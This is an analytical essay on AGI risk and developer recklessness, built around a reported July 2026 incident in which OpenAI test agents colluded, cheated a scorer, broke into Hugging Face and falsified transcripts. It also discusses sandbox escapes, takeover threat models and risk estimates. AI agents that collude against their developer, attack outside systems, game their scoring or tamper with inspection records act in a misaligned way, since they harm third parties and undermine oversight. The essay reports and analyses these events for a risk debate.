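The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most detailed example so far of AI agents pursuing a score against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It later let three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

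Some of the test tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given one of these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed other agents running in parallel, and set up an unsanctioned message board on July 8. About 1,200 agents eventually used it. They formed teams to find a general way to fool the program that scored the test, and one agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

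The attack on Hugging Face developed from this work on July 11 and wound down the next day. About 700 agents took part, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent declined to join. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the figure and that earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

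Wijk and colleagues concluded that the hundreds of agents that attacked another company were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder had reported in July that they broke in to steal solutions. The agents believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. The agents also researched how to falsify their transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

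The incident is good evidence for step 3, because the agents cooperated and attacked an outside company to get a passing grade, though nobody had told them to do either. It is also some evidence for step 4, since falsifying a transcript makes it harder for people to notice and correct bad behaviour. Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. He also notes that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely, which are large differences. The investigators did not know why so many agents stopped early on July 12, so the incident provides little evidence about whether they would have resisted a shutdown.

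OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. That makes the incident weaker evidence about the products people use, but it offers less reassurance about developing AGI, because a company could lose control of a model before releasing it.

The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators judged that any redaction important to their conclusions was noted in the report.

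The Decoder reported that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In October 2026, Christiano described the results as "very small-scale harms" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He worries that more powerful systems with the same faults could do irreversible harm.

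### How close is recursive self-improvement?

How soon such systems might arrive depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR reported on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's own index of test scores improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

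METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's rough estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real gain, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It therefore gave a wider overall range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times.

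Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's research could be moving only about twice as fast, which would happen if AI made 55 per cent of the process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Most of the remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

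People still direct the work at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

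Many safety researchers had expected AI R&D to accelerate less than they later found, which is a reason to doubt that their fears biased the finding. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

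OpenAI expects the change to go much further. Christiano noted in September that the company has predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. METR's findings cover only Anthropic, so they cannot confirm OpenAI's forecast.

Figures about code are weaker evidence of faster AI progress than they seem. AI generates about half of Google's new code, and Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Coding is only part of research, so a company could automate most of its coding without a comparable increase in how fast its models improve.

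A complete loop, in which AI does all the research, could progress at a very different pace from today's AI-assisted research. More capable AI would speed up the work, while harder problems and a limited supply of chips would slow it down. If the first generation of models took six months to produce and each later one took two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 18 months. Progress would slow if each generation took longer than the last, even with no people involved.

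Christiano thinks the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that progress might keep accelerating. If it does, he estimates that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He guesses that full automation might arrive in several months to several years. By November he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data (Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026)).

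### Which steps do sceptics reject?

*Are AI existential risks real*, published by the think tank Brookings in July 2025, rejected step 1, at least for the near future. It argued that progress was slowing and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Both claims are now out of date. It also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the survey appeared in March 2025, before most of the recent progress, and developers have never relied on scale alone.

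A better point from the same analysis is that AI has improved most at mathematics, coding and other work where a computer can check the answer. Taking control from governments would require persuasion, logistics and judgement in situations where answers can't be checked this way. A system could be superhuman at proving theorems and still be mediocre at these skills.

Brookings agrees with the companies' critics on much else. It accepts that alignment is unsolved and says that building generally intelligent systems before there is progress on it "seems to be extremely risky". It was reassured mainly because it believed there was plenty of time. Someone who has since concluded that AGI is near could use the same analysis to argue for stopping.

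Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, rejected step 1 more firmly in September 2026. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He regards appeals to recursive self-improvement as a way to avoid the technical details.

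METR's findings weaken this objection less than they may seem to, because doubling the speed of research does not bring superintelligence closer if the research is heading towards something else. But Newport does not say which abilities language models will fail to acquire, so his view is hard to test in advance. Christiano replies in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that progress must slow eventually, but that there is no evidence this will happen within four years.

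Newport calls OpenAI's July experiments reckless, comparing them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway and hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if such behaviour continues. If he is right, there is much less reason to object to building AGI at all, but poor safeguards are just as objectionable.

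Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, mainly dispute step 5. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power. On their view, AI gains power mostly as organisations adopt it, which takes years, and organisations can limit its permissions and monitor it as they do with other technology. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this view, because stricter security might well have stopped it. But it also shows the weakness of relying on such limits, because agents inside a company with strong reasons to contain them still gained access that nobody had given them.

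Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, rejects step 6. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes him comparing alignment to aviation safety. He says engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They find out that metal fatigue caused a failure, require inspections, and move on to the next fault. He expects developers to make AI safe the same way, by testing it and patching problems as they appear.

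Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares AI developers to slow-witted demons who enslave a man. They beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, each with superhuman strength. His obedience so far is very little evidence of what the copies will do.

Decker's approach should work for faults that show up in tests and leave people free to investigate. The comparison with aviation is weakest for the most dangerous faults, because an AI agent can interfere with an inspection in a way that a cracked aeroplane engine cannot. Agents have already tampered, though clumsily, with the records that inspectors would use.

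### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Many people inside the leading companies accept most of the argument. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views after two days.

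According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not dismiss it as fake. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

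Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. This makes his account of what his colleagues believe more credible, but it does not show that they are right, and he published no new technical evidence for their beliefs.

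The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more revealing because he still worked there. He wrote the next day that Coxon was correct, and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Hubinger was speaking for himself, but Anthropic would find it difficult to claim that it was unaware of a danger that the head of the relevant team had described in public.

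Its chief executive, Amodei, also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the same essay, he calls for the industry to slow down and writes that building AI "too fast is reckless".

OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder", the Cyprus Mail reported. The company released the model immediately. Six days later, Christiano, who sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

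The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Musk, whose company develops Grok, has warned about AI for more than a decade. Meta's Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in September 2026 that AI laboratories have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they "face significant liability" for it. He was acknowledging that models can do damage, but not that they might kill everyone. The case that Meta's leaders knowingly disregard a risk of extinction is therefore weaker, though they have certainly heard the warnings.

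### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

Some of the people who warn of catastrophe have estimated how likely it is. Christiano gave an estimate in a footnote to his September statement. Constantin (2026) reported a later estimate from a podcast in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) includes a recent comment by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Amodei gave his estimate at an Axios event in 2025.

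Broader groups have tended to give lower figures, although the best-known studies predate the latest advances. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
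| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (median) | Late 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
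| Christiano | September 9, 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Hubinger | September 9, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Human extinction | None given | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | November 9, 2026 | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest and easiest path | None given | About 50% |
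| Christiano, reported by Constantin | November 16, 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |

These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they describe different events, some of which include others. For example, extinction caused by AI systems that escaped control would also be a loss of control, but people could lose control and survive. The estimates also cover periods ranging from one year to a century, and some are conditional. Christiano assumes in his even-odds estimate that developers make no effort to be careful, while his one-year figure includes the effect of the precautions he expects.

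Even one person's estimates need careful reading. If the risk stayed at Christiano's first-year figure of 4 per cent a year, the three-year risk would be about 11.5 per cent. His three-year figure of 15 per cent therefore implies that the risk rises to about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. His November remark may not be much of an increase, despite the headline figure of 10 per cent, because 4 per cent was already closer to 10 than to 1 in terms of ratios.

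The estimates are not independent, either. Hinton said in November that he had been telling people AI might surpass them within 10 years, and that Christiano's talk of 18 months terrified him (Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026)). When one expert persuades another, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. The people who volunteer estimates may also be more worried than those who don't. According to Infobae, Gizmodo observed that some AI safety groups raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but thought it cynical to explain the warnings that way alone.

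Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed a 10 per cent figure from Hinton in September as "not grounded on science", Freedom Bunker reported. He is right that nobody measured it. Christiano says any such figure, including his own, is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to base it on. But Huang has no model or track record either, and he would need one to claim confidently that the risk is close to zero.

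Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, avoids the problem by asking what risk would be tolerable. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that even a 1 per cent chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him.

### Does disagreement weaken the charge?

Doubt about the danger of AGI does not remove it, though developers might say that when experts disagree this much, nobody can call the risk substantial. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the sceptics are right and the risk of AGI killing everyone is zero, and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 1 per cent, which for a population of eight billion means 80 million expected deaths.

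The superforecasters' much lower figure of 0.38 per cent would still mean about 30 million expected deaths. A 0.38 per cent risk is also more than a thousand times the limit that Compton supposedly set for igniting the atmosphere. To bring the risk down to that limit, a developer would need to be almost certain that the argument for loss of control fails.

This reasoning could apply to any frightening prediction, and if every such prediction deserved a probability of a few per cent, people could never do anything new. Forecasters are also poor at telling a chance of four in a thousand from one of four in a million. A prediction deserves more weight when it comes with a plausible mechanism and the early parts of that mechanism have been observed. The prediction that people will lose control of AI meets both conditions better than most predictions of doom. Researchers have seen AI systems cheat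 for higher scores, conceal the cheating and cooperate against their developer's wishes, but they have not seen one try to seize power from people or come close to being able to. On that evidence the risk is substantial, but no particular percentage is well established.

Disagreement about the danger matters more when judging whether developers are aware of it. An executive who has studied the arguments and sincerely sides with Newport is not consciously disregarding a risk of extinction. He may be mistaken, and he would be negligent if he had avoided looking at the evidence. An executive who believes the danger is real cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others disagree.

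Some of the uncertainty also comes from the companies, because most of the relevant research happens inside them. Christiano has complained that they hold the key information. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish's reason was that publishing it would show rivals how to go faster, which is fair. But the redactions leave outsiders, whether they doubt the danger or fear it, arguing without evidence that Anthropic has already seen.

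## Does aiming for AGI add danger that aiming for useful AI would not?

The argument that people could lose control of AI is about what the systems can do, whatever their developers call them. Some critics think the goal of AGI makes matters worse. They say nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that AGI combines the properties that make AI hard to control. They also say AGI seems valuable enough to race for, and that developers can use its promised benefits to excuse the harm they do now. If they are right, a company that aimed only at useful products would be less dangerous, even with the same staff and computers.

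### Testing a system with no fixed purpose

People decide what a footbridge or a medicine is for before they ask whether it is safe. An engineer who designs a footbridge knows roughly how many people will cross it and how strong the wind gets, so she can check that it will hold. A drug company tests a medicine at a particular dose on patients with a particular disease.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard principles, but cannot appropriately test "undefined systems" like AGI for safety (abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society). Engineers test whether a product works under its normal operating conditions. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no normal conditions, so its past results are a poor guide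 to how it will handle the next request. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper, quotes their conclusion that the quest for AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe".

A system that nobody can test fully is not necessarily unsafe, though its developer would have no good grounds for calling it safe. People are general too, and a hospital hires a doctor without testing her in every possible situation. It relies on exams, supervision and limits on what junior staff may do alone. Developers can similarly try out a general model on thousands of prescriptions before a pharmacy uses it to check them, and test whether a new model can break into computers.

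However, these tests find only the dangers that someone thought to look for, and a model's flaws, unlike a doctor's bad habits, can appear in thousands of identical copies on the same day. The July break-in at Hugging Face also showed that giving a system a narrow task, in that case a hacking test, does not make its abilities narrow. But OpenAI could have tested the agents' sandbox much more thoroughly, because a sandbox has a single, well-defined purpose, which is to keep the agents contained. Gebru and Torres therefore have a strong argument against a developer who says that its general model is safe, but a weaker one against a developer who says only that the model cannot get out.

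They also trace the ambition to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, through a series of movements that hoped to improve on human beings. According to Jaiswal, they accept that many people working on AGI don't share those views. The testing argument does not depend on this history.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. Some definitions are easy to test. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could have verified, but reaching that figure would not have shown whether the system was safe.

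In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about research. They list eight things that researchers mean by "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, how well it handles data unlike its training data, and the range of inputs it accepts. A team that says only that it wants a more general system has put off deciding which of these it wants and why. They call this "generality debt", by analogy with hasty code that takes programmers extra work to fix later. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and spread computing power more evenly among them.

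One reply is that AGI only needs a better definition. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the standard levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might help. But they think AGI appeals to people because it is a single, unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and they doubt that careful definitions can overcome the hype around the word. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is no easier to test than AGI, and OpenAI already promises something close to it in its mission. Their advice to be specific is more useful. When the goal is to predict the shape of a protein, anyone can tell whether a team has succeeded, and the team can tell when to stop.

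### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives a more direct account of what makes AGI dangerous. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he treats the three letters as standing for autonomy (how far a system acts without direction), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can take on) and intelligence (how competent it is at them). He defines full AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of the best human experts.

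The first three rows of this table follow Aguirre's own examples. The last two apply his scheme to systems that he does not place.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| A small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
| A driverless taxi | High | Low | High, at driving |
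| The agents that attacked Hugging Face | High | High | High at hacking, less clear elsewhere |

If a system lacks generality, autonomy or high capability, people keep some control over it. AlphaGo played moves that no expert foresaw, but it could only play Go. A system with little autonomy needs a person to carry out its suggestions, and that person can refuse. Ordinary safeguards will probably stop a system that isn't very capable. A system with all three properties can get around safeguards in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

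The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter requires all three. The best reason to think the goal matters is that a company trying to meet this definition is aiming for the middle of Aguirre's diagram, whereas a company that only wants useful AI could stop short of it.

All three properties in the diagram are matters of degree, and the circles don't show how much of each is too much. Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into a simple agent by writing a short program that acts on its answers and feeds the results back to it. Once a capable general model is widely available, its developer cannot easily ensure that everyone uses it only as a tool.

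### Could AI tools deliver the medicine and science?

Tool AI is AI built for bounded tasks under human direction. Aguirre's version in *Engineering the future* is fairly broad. He would allow capable general models that answer questions without acting on them, and larger systems made of several parts that people can monitor. If a tool acts alone, he wants its makers to state and justify the probability that it will exceed its limits, as makers of other safety-critical equipment do.

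The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 Aguirre wrote that such proofs were possible for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend them to much more complex ones. But a proof needs an exact statement of what it should prove. Engineers can write one for an off-switch, though it is much harder to define exactly what it would mean for a model never to mislead its users.

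Aguirre says that tools can give people "(almost) everything" they want from AI. The best evidence for this is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, though it can't do unrelated work such as drafting a contract or running a company. Newport also cites AI for studying proteins, as well as self-driving cars, as impressive systems that have very little to do with large language models. He thinks AI companies should concentrate on useful products like these.

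Protein structure suited a bounded tool unusually well, though, because researchers had one clear question, a large collection of known structures to learn from, and a way to score the answers. They have no such collection of correct answers for why promising drugs failed. A general model trained on papers from many fields might help there, and Aguirre would permit one as long as researchers directed the work. He would give up autonomous labour like Amodei's datacenter of geniuses and instead provide better tools to the millions of capable people who already exist.

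How much longer cures would take without AGI depends on what slows research down. Suppose a new drug takes four years to devise and eight years to test on patients. Tools that halved the first stage would cut the total from twelve years to ten. An AGI that reduced the first stage to almost nothing would cut it to about eight. The gap would be wider if AGI could also design shorter trials or pursue thousands of promising drugs at once. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without AGI and calls the delay "a real cost".

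Aguirre thinks tool AI has dangers too. It could give criminals expert help, flood public debate with machines posing as people, put many people out of work, and manipulate users one at a time. He compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controlled by its user, and thinks decent institutions could probably manage the risks of tool AI.

The greater difficulty is keeping AI systems as tools. *Keep the Future Human* argues that companies have a commercial reason to build AGI because it could replace workers one for one. Aguirre thinks companies expect customers to pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee, but not for software that makes the employee more productive. He underrates what customers will pay for tools, since banks pay more than $20,000 a year for a single Bloomberg terminal. But he is right that companies have more to gain from replacing workers, because an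 agent that finishes a firm's accounts saves an accountant's salary, while software that drafts them saves only some of the accountant's time.

Competition among customers adds to the pressure. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions. She follows her own system's advice because it keeps turning out to be good. Eventually her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead", and nobody is really directing the system, though it is still nominally a tool.

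A company that wanted only to sell useful AI would therefore have much of the same incentive to build general, autonomous agents, though it might move more slowly or keep a person involved for longer. Tool AI would need enforceable limits to survive as an alternative, because one company's good intentions would not be enough.

### The prize and the promise

Desmarais reports that Altman, who heads a company whose mission is built around AGI, wrote on his blog in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Several firms can sell good accounting software at the same time, but if people believe that the first company to build AGI will gain enormous power, coming second looks like losing, which gives developers a reason to hurry that most software companies don't have.

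The prospect of AGI also attracts money. Labour costs make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, so even a small share of them would be worth trillions. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) points to the funding round of up to $40 billion OpenAI announced in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up, with AGI research as a stated purpose. Alex Hanna and a co-author say in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI also help to motivate Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project.

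It is hard to tell how much of this money was attracted by the promise of AGI and how much by ChatGPT, already a very successful product. Governments and companies can also race to build more general AI without using the term. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which began before "AGI" was a fashionable term. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed.

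Belsunces Gonçalves mainly argues that AGI is an example of "deep hype". Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. In deep hype, people promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check the promise now, so it keeps attracting money and attention.

This described AGI better in 2025 than it does now. Several of the quoted forecasts came with dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and in January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce. Neither looks foolish in December 2026. The paper's doubts about AGI's feasibility have held up less well than its point about benefits. Developers have given dates for the arrival of AGI much more readily than for the cures and abundance that are supposed to follow.

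Those benefits matter to the charge of recklessness because developers cite them as justification. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change. On this reasoning, it is better to build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.

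Judging such an argument requires knowing how likely AGI is to solve climate change, how much sooner it would do so than existing methods, and how much of the work bounded tools could do. Without such estimates, a large enough promise can outweigh any present harm. Häggström found the same weakness in expected-value reasoning about tiny chances of disaster, though here it favours going ahead. Altman uses a milder version of the argument when he says OpenAI buys huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue because of its "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". If only investors' money is at stake, whether to accept that reasoning is mostly up to them, but it is a poor answer to people who suffer harms they didn't agree to.

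On DAIR's page about *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres also accuse the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harm its systems already cause. The accusation is fair against a company that talks about extinction while neglecting its current users, but it is not evidence that the danger of extinction is unreal.

### How much depends on the words?

A developer might reply that it is better to state an ambitious goal openly. Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", and outsiders can provide some of it by comparing the company's conduct with its published Charter. They can't use Alibaba's corporate mission to judge its pursuit of AGI in the same way, because the mission does not mention it.

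Developers can also argue that general ability comes from training at scale, whatever a company's mission. A language model learns to predict text about law, chemistry, cooking and computer code, and to predict it well, it has to learn something about each subject. A company that wanted only a good customer-service assistant might still find that a general model was the cheapest way to get one. This is a good reply about generality but a weaker one about autonomy, because developers choose to train models on long tasks, give them access to other software and let them run unsupervised.

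OpenAI's change of tone is a rough test of whether the wording matters. The company played down AGI in its April 2026 principles, but this did not visibly slow its work, and it released GPT-6 Astra less than five months later. In the same principles, though, it promised "truly general AI" for as many people as possible, so it had changed its emphasis but not its goal.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which leave AGI out of their missions but still train large general models and turn them into agents. The incidents METR documented came from all the major developers, not only OpenAI. Aiming for AGI also doesn't prevent a company from doing bounded work, as Google DeepMind showed with AlphaFold.

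A company's real goal can still affect its decisions. Newport thinks OpenAI ran its July experiments carelessly because it saw the hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He relies partly on unnamed sources and allows that OpenAI's interest in going public may have given it a commercial reason to do well on the test. One of his readers objected that developers have to test unsupervised agents because other people will use them anyway. That may justify such tests, but not running them in a poorly sealed environment.

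The goal probably matters most when a company has to decide whether to stop developing a system further. A company that wants a coding assistant can decide that its assistant is good enough and that more autonomy would add more risk than value. A company pursuing AGI has less reason to stop there, because more autonomy and generality are part of what it wants. Most of the extra danger therefore comes from what developers choose to train for, how much freedom they give their systems, and whether they are willing to leave a capability unbuilt. Dropping the term "AGI" would not change those choices, and a company that made them without using the term would be equally open to the charge of recklessness.

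## Could the benefits justify the risk, and who has agreed to it?

Taking a substantial risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, and AI developers say the benefits of AGI would justify it. They expect cures for many diseases, much faster economic growth and a surge in scientific discovery. If they are right, delay would also lead to deaths that AGI could have prevented, and anyone who wants developers to slow down has to count those deaths. But a catastrophe would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

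### What developers promise

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI fitting about a century of scientific progress into a decade. Altman writes of universal prosperity. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once machines can do all economically valuable work, the economy could grow about as fast as people add computers and robots. Computing hardware has historically improved by 20 to 30 per cent a year. An economy growing at 25 per cent a year doubles in about three years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

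AI has so far achieved more in science than in the wider economy. AI systems solved frontier proofs in mathematics early in 2026, according to *Timing superintelligence; AIs solve frontier math proofs; a new ML research benchmark* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. But a computer can check a proof quickly, while a new drug needs years of trials in patients. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner wrote that AI's transformative effects on the economy were still to come. The largest benefits, like the catastrophe, are therefore forecasts.

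### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion. Suppose AGI would end all these deaths the moment it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. It would also save lives if researchers used the year to make AGI safer, because each percentage point they took off the chance of extinction would save 82 million people on average. The delay breaks even when

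reduction in risk × 8.2 billion = 62 million,

which gives a reduction of about 0.76 percentage points. If AGI prevented only a tenth of deaths, 0.076 points would be enough.

The number of deaths is reliable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 170,000 a day, which comes to the same total. The assumption that AGI would prevent them all is extreme, since they include deaths from car crashes, murders and wars as well as disease. The time cures would take to spread matters less. If they took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year and still lead to about one year's worth of preventable deaths. But the total should exclude deaths that bounded AI tools or ordinary medical research would have prevented anyway.

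The size of the initial risk determines how demanding the break-even point is. The table uses three of the extinction-risk estimates given earlier, with Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" rounded down to 10.

| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share of that risk a year must remove if AGI would end all deaths | Share if AGI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | Cannot break even | 20% |
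| 3% (AI specialists in the same tournament) | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10% (Hubinger) | 7.6% | 0.8% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and expects extraordinary benefits from AGI should not want any delay. On Hubinger's estimate, a year's delay is justified if it removes about a thirteenth of the danger, even if AGI would end death. Nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk, but that seems a modest goal for a year used well. If the year were wasted, just as many people would die during the delay, with no reduction in risk.

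The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If cures gave those people ten more years on average, and extinction took forty years from everyone, the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.19 points. It would return to 0.76 if AGI let everyone live for centuries, because the old would then lose as much as the young by dying early.

The calculation also leaves out quality of life. The case for hurrying is stronger if AGI would free people from pain and drudgery, and weaker if it would take away work they value.

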